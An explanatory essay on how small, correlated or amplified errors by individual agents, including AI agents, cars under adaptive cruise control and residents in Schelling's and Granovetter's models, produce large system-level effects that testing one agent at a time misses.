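# How small errors by individual agents add up to large system-level effects, and why testing agents one at a time misses them

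## When small errors cancel and when they add up

In many systems, agents act on one another or make the same kind of decision side by side. Examples include cars on a motorway, programs that set prices, software that screens job applicants, and teams of language models that divide up a task. All of these agents make small errors. In some groups the errors cancel, and the group does far better than its members. In others, an error too small to be worth fixing in one agent has a large effect on the whole system, and testing that agent alone may give little warning of it.

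The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote is almost always right when there are many voters and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) largely rejects the premises of this result as unrealistic. In safety engineering, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) note in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that an accident can happen while every part is working, because the parts interact in an unsafe way. Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that most AI audits look at a model in isolation, although the components around it can amplify, dampen or nullify one another's effects. The AI developer Anthropic raised the possibility in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that harmless quirks of individual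 agents might compound into unwanted system-wide outcomes.

### Terms

An *agent* is anything that acts on what it observes, such as a person, a car's speed controller, a pricing program, or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) with access to tools. An *error* is a departure of one agent's output from what its users wanted. Specialists in dependable computing make finer distinctions. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call the possible cause a fault, the deviation in the system's state an error, and a breach of what the system should deliver a failure. In their terms, an error need not end in a failure, since a later step may correct it.

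Errors can be random or systematic. A kitchen scale has a random error if its readings vary by five grams either way, and a *bias*, an error that goes in the same direction on average, if it reads five grams heavy every time. Weighing the flour a hundred times and averaging the readings removes most of the random error but none of the bias. The JCGM, the committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a predictable ...", and adds that a correction can compensate for it once it is known.

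An *isolated audit* is a test of one agent without the other agents it will meet in use. A *system-level effect* is an outcome visible only in the whole group, such as a traffic jam.

### Averages

Suppose that 1,000 appraisers value the same house, and that each misses the true price by a random amount with a standard deviation, *s*, of 20,000 euros. The standard deviation measures the typical size of a miss; its square is the variance. When errors are independent, meaning that one appraiser's miss carries no information about another's, their variances add. The sum of *n* errors then has variance *ns*² and standard deviation *s*√*n*, and dividing by *n* gives the standard deviation of the average:

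*s* / √*n*

For 1,000 appraisers that is about 632 euros. Overestimates and underestimates have mostly cancelled.

Now let all the appraisers read the same market report, too cheerful about some houses and too gloomy about others. Each appraiser's error has a shared part, which comes from the report, and a private part. If the shared part accounts for a fraction *r* of the variance, then *r* is also the correlation between any two appraisers' errors. Averaging shrinks the private part and leaves the shared part alone, so the variance of the average is *rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*n*, or, rearranged:

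*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) derives the same expression, by the same split, for AI agents that run on one underlying model. With *r* above zero the variance never falls below *rs*², however many agents join. A correlation of 0.05 is enough to spoil most of the benefit:

| Appraisers | Typical error of the average, *r* = 0 | Typical error of the average, *r* = 0.05 |
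|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 euros | 20,000 euros |
| 10 | 6,325 | 7,616 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 4,879 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 4,514 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4,472 |

At 1,000 appraisers, the weak correlation has made the group's typical error seven times as large. Yet anyone who compared two appraisers would hardly notice the correlation, because one's error would explain only 0.25% of the variance in the other's. Statisticians often restate the formula as an effective group size, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which can never exceed 1/*r*. As a group, the thousand appraisers are about as accurate as twenty independent ones. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

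Appraisers can make correlated errors even if they have never met. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who vote in secret without influencing one another still tend to be right and wrong together, because they share evidence, concepts and methods, or were simply in the same hot room. Copies of one computer program have much more in common. Negatively correlated errors would cancel faster than independent ones, but a large group can't have much negative correlation on average. Among 1,000 agents, the average correlation between pairs can't go below −1/999.

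Over many transactions, a small bias can add up to more than much larger random errors. Suppose a payment program gets each bill wrong by a random amount of about one euro and also overcharges by an average of one cent. Over a million bills, the bias adds up to 10,000 euros, while the random errors add up to only about 1,000 euros in either direction, because the total bias grows with the number of bills, *n*, and the total random error grows with √*n*.

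### Steps in series

When one agent's output is the next one's input, their errors may not average out at all. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each step is done correctly 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance that the job succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance of getting through the first 69 steps without a mistake is just under one half.

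Multiplying success rates in this way gives only a baseline, because agents may recover from a mistake and because mistakes at different steps need not be independent. Aksu gives bounds for steps whose errors may be related in any way, and they show how much dependence matters. If each of a hundred steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the success rate for the whole job can be anywhere from zero to 99 per cent. The rate is zero if the mistakes never coincide, so that every job contains exactly one. It is 99 per cent if all the mistakes fall on the same one job in a hundred. Positive correlation between errors therefore helps a chain of steps succeed, even though it makes an average less accurate.

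Recovering from errors can change the result just as much. Suppose a checker after every step accepts 90 per cent of correct work and 10 per cent of incorrect work, and the agent retries whatever the checker rejects. Aksu shows that such a checker multiplies the odds that accepted work is correct by the ratio of the two rates, which here is nine. The odds at each step rise from 99:1 to 891:1, and the hundred-step job now succeeds about 89 per cent of the time. This assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, it will accept more of the agent's incorrect work, and the factor of nine will fall towards one.

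Analysts have used the same arithmetic for a single AI agent on a long task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calculated that if the risk of failure per unit of task length is constant, success falls exponentially with task length, and an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In 2026 he concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cautions that such data cannot show whether it does. If some tasks are simply harder than others, agents fail early on the hard ones and the remaining tasks are mostly easy, so the overall risk appears to decline even when it is constant within every task. Plain multiplication therefore gives a first estimate, which may well be too pessimistic for long chains.

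### Gain

The number of errors grows over a series of steps, and an error can also become larger as agents pass it on. *Gain* is the factor by which an agent enlarges or shrinks a disturbance before passing it to the next agent.

If a shop orders ten boxes more than usual, and each of the twenty suppliers in a line adds 10 per cent to any increase to be safe, each supplier has a gain of 1.1. The last supplier's orders go up by 10 × 1.1^20, or about 67 boxes, even though each supplier added only 10 per cent. With a gain of 0.9, the increase would shrink to about one box by the end of the line, too little for anyone there to notice.

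If the last agent's output feeds back to the first, the line becomes a *feedback loop*, and the disturbance goes round again. Each lap multiplies it by the product of all the agents' gains. If an agent with a gain of 1.2 is paired with one of 0.8, the product is 0.96, and disturbances die out. If the second agent's gain is 0.9 instead, the product is 1.08, and the disturbance doubles in about nine laps. The first agent's gain is 1.2 in both pairings, so we can't tell from that number alone whether the agent is safe to use.

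A loop whose gain is just below one can still amplify a steady push many times over. If the gain per lap is *g*, a steady push of size 1 has a total effect of 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*). The total is twice the original effect at *g* = 0.5, ten times at 0.9, and a hundred times at 0.99. When *g* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, though in practice something stops it, such as a warehouse filling up or a car coming to a stop.

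Designers can limit how much errors grow by leaving slack between the parts of a system. Dulac and colleagues attribute much of air traffic control's safety to this slack. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, with few, carefully limited handovers between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake before it matters.

### Majorities

Voting turns many small leanings into one decision. Suppose 10,001 people choose between a northern and a southern site for a hospital, and each independently has a 51 per cent chance of preferring the north. The expected northern vote is about 5,101, with a standard deviation of 50. The north loses only if its vote falls about 100 below that, or two standard deviations, so it wins about 98 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters it would win about 74 per cent of the time, and with 101 about 58 per cent.

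If the northern site is better, then by Condorcet's theorem the crowd is nearly always right, even though each voter is barely competent. If the southern site is better, the same crowd is nearly always wrong. Aksu shows that adding independent voters makes the majority more reliable when each voter's chance of being right is above exactly one half, and less reliable when it is below.

Correlation between voters can weaken the effect of a small bias while making each outcome much harder to predict from the average voter. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates a correlated vote by an independent one, replacing *n* with the effective group size. At a correlation of *r* = 0.05, the 10,001 voters count as about 20, and the north's chance of winning drops from 98 per cent to about 54. The small lean now has little effect because whatever the voters share swings most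 of them together, sometimes north and sometimes south.

Correlation between voters' errors also limits what voting can repair, even when it is weak. Suppose nine cases in ten are ordinary and one is a trick case. Any voter gets 80 per cent of the ordinary cases right but only 30 per cent of the trick ones. A single voter is then right 75 per cent of the time, and the correlation between two voters' correctness is only 0.12. A committee of 1,001 voters gets practically all the ordinary cases right and practically all the trick ones wrong, so it scores 90 per cent. It does better than a single voter overall, but worse on the trick cases.

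Adding more voters will not remove those last ten per cent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a floor on the error rate for a model in which each vote depends on a shared component and a private one. For judges who are right 80 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between the scores behind their votes, their formula puts the error rate of an infinitely large committee at about 12 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for one judge. Aksu adds that the floor exists only if shared circumstances can push each voter's chance of being right below one half. If each voter had been right 55 per cent of the time on the trick cases, a big enough committee would have got those right as well.

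### Thresholds

A *threshold* is a number of agents, or a strength of influence, beyond which the group's behaviour changes in kind. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a minute, and 100 programs each send it 9.9. The server answers all 990. If each program sends 2 per cent more, the total rises to about 1,010, and the queue of unanswered requests grows by about ten a minute, reaching about 600 after an hour. If the programs also resend requests that haven't been answered, the repeats add to the load and the queue grows faster still.

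The same 2 per cent would have had no effect at half the load. Below a threshold, a system can absorb errors completely, whereas averaging only reduces them. The people who run the system may conclude from long experience that errors of that size are harmless.

The gain and majority examples both have a threshold. A disturbance that goes round a loop a hundred times shrinks to less than a hundredth of its size if the gain is 0.95 per lap, and grows about 130-fold if it is 1.05. When the gain is near one, a measurement error of a few per cent can therefore make a growing disturbance look like a shrinking one, or the reverse. In a large vote with independent voters, raising each voter's chance of choosing an option from 49 to 51 per cent reverses the result.

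### What a test of one agent measures

An isolated audit usually gives the agent a fixed set of inputs, compares its outputs with known answers, and reports the share that were wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the average success rate on a set of tasks as the dominant way to evaluate AI agents. If an agent gets 380 of 400 questions right, its score is 95 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The formula is again *s*/√*n*, where *n* is now the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the United States' standards institute, says that such a score can stand for accuracy on those particular questions or on the wider universe of similar questions. Buyers usually care about the second, which carries more uncertainty.

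Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average also does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often at random. The difference may not matter much for a single agent, but it matters much more when five copies vote. If each copy fails independently on 5 per cent of attempts, the majority is wrong about once in 860 cases, compared with once in 20 if all the copies fail on the same 5 per cent of tasks.

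Engineers still have good reasons to start by testing single agents. They can test an agent before the rest of the system exists, repeat the test after each change, and compare rival products on equal terms. Rabanser and colleagues grant that a mean success rate gives developers a clear target to improve. When the agent fails, they know which part to repair. Improving single agents can also greatly improve the whole system. Raising the success rate of each step in the hundred-step job from 99 to 99.9 per cent would raise the success rate of the whole job from 37 to about 90 per cent. Testing combinations of agents also takes far more work. Fifty agents make 1,225 different pairs, and groups of three and differences in the order in which agents act would add many more cases.

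## Mild preferences and collective thresholds: the models of Schelling and Granovetter

A group can produce a result that none of its members wanted even when nobody has made an error. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that a city can become sharply segregated even if every resident would be content in an evenly mixed neighbourhood. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a slight difference in one person's caution can decide whether a crowd riots.

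Schelling's model is about preferences rather than errors, but it also bears on how small errors spread, because a chain of moves unfolds in the same way whether people move because of a preference or a mistake. Testing any one of his simulated residents would reveal nothing to correct, since each knows what they want and acts on it.

### Schelling's grid

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, placed 138 counters at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving the other squares empty. The counters were of two colours, in about equal numbers. Each stood for a resident, whose neighbours were the people on the eight surrounding squares. Every resident wanted at least half of his neighbours to share his colour, and did not mind if all of them did.

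Schelling then took the discontented residents one at a time and moved each to the nearest empty square that met the resident's demand. Some of these moves made other residents discontented, so he continued until nobody wanted to move.

At the start, about half of the average resident's neighbours were of his own colour, and 43 residents were discontented. By the end, that share had risen to five-sixths for one colour and four-fifths for the other, and the number of residents with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling moved people in a different order, he got a more extreme result, in which two-thirds of residents had no neighbour of the other colour.

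The segregation grew through a feedback loop. A resident with eight neighbours, four of each colour, is just content. If one of the four like him moves away, only three of his remaining seven neighbours, or 43 per cent, share his colour, and he leaves too. His departure takes a neighbour from everyone of his colour nearby, and his arrival elsewhere may push someone of the other colour below half.

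Segregation depends heavily on the share of like neighbours that residents demand. When they wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, segregation was slight, with fewer than 60 per cent of neighbours sharing a resident's colour at the end. Schelling found that segregation rises steeply as the demand increases from about 35 to 50 per cent, because three effects compound: more people are discontented at the start, each of them moves to a place with more of his own colour, and each move unsettles more people who had been content.

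An interviewer could not have predicted this by talking to one resident, or even to all 138, because each would truthfully say that an even mix suited him. If the two colours alternated like the squares of a chessboard, every resident away from the edges would have four neighbours of each colour and would be content. The same answers therefore fit both a mixed city and a segregated one. To predict the outcome, the interviewer would also have to know where everyone started and work through the moves.

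Schelling also warned against inferring from the final board alone that the residents disliked the other colour. He got a similar pattern from residents who wanted three neighbours of their own colour and did not care who lived on the other five squares. About 75 per cent of their neighbours ended up sharing their colour.

### Gradual preferences and random choices

Residents in Schelling's model reject a neighbourhood where 49 per cent of people are like them, but find one with 50 per cent as good as one with 100. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, Bruch and Mare (2006) argued that high levels of segregation depend on this sharp cut-off.

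They simulated a city of 250,000 homes, 15 per cent of them vacant, and measured segregation by the index of dissimilarity, *D*. The index runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of either group that would have to move for every district to have the same mix. The city became highly segregated when residents had a cut-off, but *D* levelled off at about 0.1 when a neighbourhood's appeal rose in proportion to the share of the resident's own group.

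Bruch and Mare's explanation depended on residents in their simulation choosing partly at random, which put a few in areas with hardly anyone of their own group. If preferences are gradual, each such arrival makes the area slightly more attractive to the next person of that group, which leads to more mixing, whereas one arrival usually doesn't affect anyone's choice if everyone has a cut-off.

Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, reran the simulation and found that gradual preferences prevented segregation only when choices were highly random. In the model, the probability of choosing a home is proportional to *e*^(*βF*), where *F* is the appeal of its neighbourhood and a larger *β* gives appeal more weight relative to chance. Bruch and Mare had reported a *D* of about 0.1 for *β* = 1. At that *β*, a resident with a cut-off who faces equal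 numbers of acceptable and unacceptable homes picks an unacceptable one 27 per cent of the time. When *β* was 2 or more, gradual preferences also produced segregation.

A simplified city with only two neighbourhoods shows why the result flips. Let *m* be the share of one group that lives in the first neighbourhood, and let the other group be its mirror image. If everyone chooses again in each round, the next value of *m* is:

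*e*^(*βm*) / (*e*^(*βm*) + *e*^(*β*(1 − *m*)))

Near an even split, this formula multiplies any small imbalance by a gain of *β*/2 each round. With *β* = 1, a share of 51 per cent becomes 50.5 per cent, and the imbalance dies out. With *β* = 3, 51 per cent becomes 51.5 per cent, and the imbalance grows until about 93 per cent of each group lives in its own neighbourhood. The threshold is *β* = 2, where the gain is one. Below it, residents' random mistakes keep the city mixed even though everyone would prefer to live among their own group.

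In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare (2008) acknowledged an error in their computer code and accepted that gradual preferences can lead to high segregation if they are strong enough. They still maintained that the shape of preferences matters. When *β* is below about 5, a cut-off produces more segregation than a gradual preference. Above that, both lead to high segregation, and gradual preferences do so faster because people keep moving towards areas with ever more of their own group. Van de Rijt and colleagues had found more segregation with gradual preferences at high *β*, but Bruch and Mare attributed the difference to stopping the simulation too early.

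The two teams also disagreed about people who like diversity. Van de Rijt and colleagues simulated residents who liked an even mix best, and found that they could segregate too if they responded to small changes and seldom chose at random. Bruch and Mare objected that these residents were unrealistically exacting. Only an exactly even split fully satisfied them, so a single newcomer could unsettle the neighbourhood. They also preferred being in the majority to being in the minority.

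### Evidence from American cities

Survey data from Detroit support that objection, at least for Black residents. In 1976 and 1992, interviewers showed people drawings of fifteen houses with their own in the middle, and asked whether they would move into the neighbourhood shown. In 1992, at least 85 per cent of Black respondents were willing to live in areas anywhere from 29 to 86 per cent white.

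White respondents were much less flexible. In 1976 half of them said they would move into an area that was 21 per cent Black, 26 per cent into one that was 36 per cent Black, and 16 per cent into one that was 57 per cent Black. By 1992 over 40 per cent said they would move into the 36 per cent Black area, and about 28 per cent into the 57 per cent Black area. Most white respondents therefore wanted a share of white neighbours well above the half that Schelling's residents asked for.

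Bruch and Mare put these preferences into their corrected simulation. Segregation was high when each group had its own preferences as measured in 1992, and higher still when everyone had the white respondents' preferences. When everyone had the Black respondents' preferences, *D* was only about 0.1. Bruch and Mare attribute this to the wide range of mixes that Black respondents found acceptable. If a few people move in or out, the neighbours are still content, and no chain of moves begins.

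These surveys recorded answers about imaginary streets, and respondents may have treated race as a sign of something else, such as poverty. Even if the answers were accurate, the simulation would show only that such preferences are enough to segregate a city. Segregation in real cities also had other causes. American courts enforced private covenants against selling homes to Black buyers until 1948, and Congress did not ban discrimination in most of the housing market until the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

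Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and sorting by income. He said he was not claiming they mattered less, and that on grounds of civil rights and social equity his own subject might be the least important of the three. Bruch and Mare likewise set aside discrimination by estate agents and lenders. None of these simulations can therefore be used to work out how much of a real city's segregation comes from preferences and how much from institutions.

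Residential patterns alone do not show what caused them either. Schelling noticed that every Chicago neighbourhood that was between 25 and 75 per cent nonwhite in 1940 became entirely nonwhite within ten years. White families' preferences could have produced that pattern, but so could rules that shut Black families out of most other districts.

Specialists disagree about how much preferences contribute to residential segregation. In *Ethnic preferences and residential segregation*, van de Rijt writes that the prevailing view among demographers is that institutional discrimination is the essential cause, but he thinks simulations of preferences call this view into question. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online notebook, calls the model beautiful but says it has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. Mixed neighbourhoods also do not always tip. In *Global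 Neighborhoods*, Logan and Zhang (2010) found that some neighbourhoods in multiethnic American metropolitan regions moved towards relatively stable integration between 1980 and 2000.

Schelling's model shows that mild preferences can produce strong segregation, so strong segregation is not proof of strong prejudice. It also gives a reason to doubt that segregation would end if its original cause disappeared. Once two groups live apart, nobody who dislikes being in a small minority wants to be the first to move into the other group's area.

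### Granovetter's crowd

The residents in Schelling's main example all had the same preference. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, looked at groups whose members differ. He gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins.

In a hypothetical crowd of a hundred people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all hundred riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but everyone else would need at least two rioters before joining, so the first person would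 riot alone.

Anyone who compared the two crowds person by person would find 99 identical pairs and one pair whose thresholds differed by a single point. The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. Granovetter imagined that newspapers would nonetheless describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

In the first crowd, if anyone's threshold goes up by one, the riot stops growing when the number of rioters reaches that person's old threshold. Raising 50 to 51, for example, leaves fifty rioters. If anyone's threshold goes down by one, everybody still riots. An interviewer who could measure thresholds only to the nearest five could not tell which outcome to expect.

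Granovetter described the process with a short equation. If *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd rioting at step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less, then:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*, which means that everyone whose threshold has been reached is already taking part.

Crowds with a more ordinary mix of thresholds can also change abruptly. Suppose the hundred thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. By Granovetter's equation, about four people riot if the standard deviation is 12, and nearly all hundred riot if it is 12.5, even though the average threshold is the same. A wider spread puts a few more people at the low end, and just past a standard deviation of about 12.2 there are enough of them to set off nearly everyone else.

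Chance can matter as much as any difference between populations. Granovetter considered crowds of a hundred drawn at random from a city where each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is held by one per cent of the people. About 37 per cent of such crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. Another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. Just over half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although in a crowd with exactly the city's mix of thresholds, everyone would riot.

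People also pay more attention to their friends than to strangers. When Granovetter and his colleagues added friendships to the simulation, the crowd that had produced a hundred rioters most often produced just one. The crowd that had produced one rioter seldom produced more than five or ten. The large riot had depended on each new rioter prompting the next person to join, and almost any change in who influenced whom could interrupt that sequence.

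Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes a group's behaviour less sensitive to its exact make-up and easier to predict. Small errors by individuals can fill gaps in the thresholds that would otherwise stop the chain. In Granovetter's second crowd, for instance, if either of the two people with a threshold of 2 joined on impulse after the first window broke, the other would follow, and then so would everyone else.

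The model applies only where people respond to one another, so it does not cover a street of people who all open umbrellas because it has started to rain. It is also hard to test, because a person's threshold is difficult to measure before they act.

Granovetter reports one attempt to predict behavior from thresholds, by David Dozier, who used data on family planning in 23 Korean villages from 1964 to 1973. Dozier inferred women's thresholds from when they adopted family planning. He estimated how thresholds depended on women's characteristics in 18 villages, then used those estimates to predict adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were far better than those of standard methods that ignored thresholds, and many were almost fully accurate. When they explained less than half, his predictions were worse.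 Granovetter advises caution, because Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics before the period began.

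## Cruise control that is stable in one car and unstable in a line of cars

How a car follows the one in front is much easier to measure than a person's threshold for joining a riot, so traffic engineers can predict from tests on one car whether a small slowdown will grow into a jam.

Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed. Adaptive cruise control also measures the distance to the car ahead, usually by radar. The driver chooses a top speed and a following gap, and the system drives at that speed unless it has to slow down to keep the gap. By mid-2018, it was available on 16 of the 20 best-selling cars in the United States.

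A cruise control system is *plant stable* if the car settles at a steady speed and gap behind a leader that drives steadily. It is *string stable* if a disturbance, such as a brief slowdown, shrinks as it passes down a line of cars. A driver can easily tell whether the system is plant stable, but a lack of string stability mostly affects the cars behind.

### Phantom jams

Human drivers are often string unstable too. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 people drive round a circular track with no bottleneck. Traffic flowed evenly at first, but then small fluctuations in driving turned it into a jam (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025, *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*). Engineers call this a *phantom traffic jam*. It moves backwards along the road as cars join it at the rear and leave at the front. In a later ring experiment, Tadaki and colleagues found that these jams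 depend on how densely cars fill the road (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*).

The disturbance grows because followers react late. Suppose a leader slows by 3 metres per second and the car behind does the same two seconds later. By then the follower has come 6 metres closer. If it aims to stay one second behind, its target gap shrinks by only 3 metres at the lower speed. To regain the other 3 metres, it must drive more slowly than the leader for a while, so the next car faces a bigger slowdown than the leader's.

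### The gain from car to car

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, described a car under adaptive cruise control by an equation for its acceleration at time *t*:

*k*₁[*s*(*t* − *τ*) − *η* − *Tv*(*t*)] + *k*₂[*u*(*t* − *τ*) − *v*(*t*)]

Here *s* is the gap to the leader, *v* is the car's own speed and *u* is the leader's. The car aims for a gap of *η* metres plus the distance it covers in *T* seconds. The first bracket is the difference between the actual gap and that target, and the second is the difference in speed. The numbers *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the car responds to each, and *τ* is the delay in its sensors.

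To find out whether a disturbance grows, engineers break it down into smooth oscillations, some fast and some slow, and work out the gain for each. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, give the gain from one car to the next when there is no sensor delay:

√[(*k*₁² + *k*₂²*ω*²) / ((*k*₁ − *ω*²)² + *ω*²(*k*₂ + *k*₁*T*)²)]

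The frequency *ω* is 2π divided by the number of seconds the oscillation takes to repeat. A line of identical cars is string stable if the gain is at most one at every frequency. Rearranging the formula turns this into a condition on the car's settings:

*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2

A longer time gap or a stronger response makes the condition easier to meet, and a sensor delay makes it harder. Plant stability is much easier to achieve. Without a delay, a single car settles behind its leader for any positive *k*₁ and *k*₂, so a test of whether it settles would pass many cars that are unstable in a line.

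### Seven models on the road

Gunter, Gloudemans and their co-workers tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers and recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving. In most of the tests, a single car followed a leader. The leader held a series of steady speeds, switched back and forth between two speeds, or slowed by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds. GPS receivers recorded both cars.

The researchers then looked for the values of *k*₁, *k*₂, *T*, *τ* and *η* that best reproduced each car's speed at its shortest and longest following settings. They fitted the equation to a small part of the data and checked it against the rest, where its predicted speeds were typically off by less than one metre per second. All seven models were string unstable at both settings.

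None of them came close to stability. With the fitted values, the left side of the condition above is between about 0.3 and 0.9, but stability requires at least 2, even before allowing for the delay. Choosing a longer gap did not help much. On the model labelled Vehicle A, the longest setting raised *T* from 0.8 to 2.1 seconds but also halved *k*₂, so the left side rose only from 0.59 to 0.74.

To check the prediction, the team lined up seven Vehicle A cars, all at the shortest setting, behind a computer-controlled leader. When the leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph, each car braked harder than the one in front. The last car slowed by 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, so the system handed control back to the driver.

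A disturbance that grows from 6 to 25 mph over seven cars has an average gain of (25/6)^(1/7), or about 1.23 per car. At that rate the first follower would slow by 7.4 mph instead of 6, a difference its driver would hardly notice. The true gain may have been higher, because the last car's system switched off before the slowdown was complete.

The two-car tests had predicted this. When Gunter and colleagues simulated the same line of cars with the values fitted to a single Vehicle A, the disturbance grew to 21 mph, an average gain of 1.20 per car. The prediction was about 2.5 per cent too low per car, but over seven cars that compounded to a shortfall of 4 mph, so the simulation did not show the last car's system switching off. Engineers could therefore have found the fault by testing one car at a time, if they had compared the size of the follower's slowdown with the leader's as well as checking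 that the car kept its distance and settled down.

The other six models were never driven in a line of identical cars, so the evidence that they are unstable in a line comes from the fitted equation. In simulations, the worst model's cruise control, at its shortest following setting, switched off in any line of more than four cars, while a hybrid hatchback's stayed on in lines of up to fifteen. The equation fitted the hybrid less well because that car braked strongly but accelerated gently, and the equation treats braking and acceleration alike.

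### Disturbances that die out

A line of cars can be string unstable even if only some disturbances grow. Gunter, Janssen and their co-workers studied a 2015 luxury electric car and found that at the shortest following setting, oscillations that took longer than about 18 seconds to repeat grew from car to car, while faster ones died out. At the longest setting, only oscillations that took longer than about 53 seconds grew. When a simulated lead car sped up and slowed down every 31 seconds, the oscillation grew along a line of cars at the shortest setting and shrank along a line at the longest.

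A test on a short line of cars can therefore be misleading. The researchers simulated sudden slowdowns passing through cars at the longest setting. The disturbance shrank over the first fifteen cars, so anyone testing a line of that length would have thought the system safe. But it began to grow again in lines of more than about thirty cars.

The formula for the gain explains the reversal. Much of a sudden slowdown at first consists of fast oscillations, which fade from car to car. The slow oscillations start small, but the most strongly amplified of them grows by about 4.5 per cent per car, so it roughly doubles over fifteen cars and nearly quadruples over thirty. An analysis of one car's gain at every frequency would have revealed the problem that a fifteen-car test missed.

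### Later tests of commercial systems

Early simulations had raised hopes that adaptive cruise control would end traffic jams. In one from 2001, congestion almost disappeared when a fifth of the cars used it. But researchers had to guess how the systems would behave, because manufacturers do not publish their control programs. Many of the simulations also left out the delays in how real cars respond.

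Korbmacher and colleagues reviewed simulations, track experiments and road tests up to 2025 and concluded that the systems on sale were still not string stable. Researchers in Sweden tested five cars from four manufacturers and measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds, with clear signs of instability. A 2021 test of ten cars on a Hungarian proving ground also found instability. In 2019, seven cars drove nearly 500 kilometres together on public roads, and lines of more than three or four became so unstable that they risked collisions. The review's most recent tests of factory-fitted systems date from 2021, so they do not show how models sold since then behave.

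The review attributes the problem to manufacturers' priorities. A system that responds gently gives its own passengers a smooth ride but makes the cars behind brake harder. Longer time gaps helped in some tests, but they also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. Letting cars exchange data by radio works better. In a 2014 experiment, the same four cars were string unstable with ordinary adaptive cruise control and string stable when they communicated. This approach would require many more cars to have compatible equipment.

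Whether these systems make traffic worse depends on how the people they replace would have driven. Korbmacher and colleagues think the systems often perform worse than human drivers, mainly because they respond slowly and don't anticipate. Both Gunter studies left the question open because neither measured human drivers under the same conditions.

### Cars that damp waves

A few cars with a gain well below one can calm traffic in which the other cars amplify disturbances. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated Sugiyama's experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring, one of which could control its own speed. They told the other drivers to close any gap that opened. Once a wave had formed, the automated car began driving close to the traffic's average speed, slowing only when it got too near the car ahead. When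 the car ahead sped up, the automated car let a gap open, and when the car ahead braked, the gap absorbed most of the slowdown.

The researchers made three runs, each with a different control method. The table compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period with control active.

| Method of control | Variation in speed (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Cars per hour |
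|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, target speed set by an observer | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| Trained human driver | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| Computer, target speed from its own recent average | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The effect depended on choosing the right speed. In the first run the traffic was smoothest when the controlled car aimed for 7.5 metres per second. At 8 metres per second the car was faster than the traffic, so it kept catching up with the car ahead and braking, and the wave came back. When the researchers returned to 7.5, the variation in speed fell only to 1.14 metres per second, above the 0.64 they had measured before. The wave also returned after they switched the controller off.

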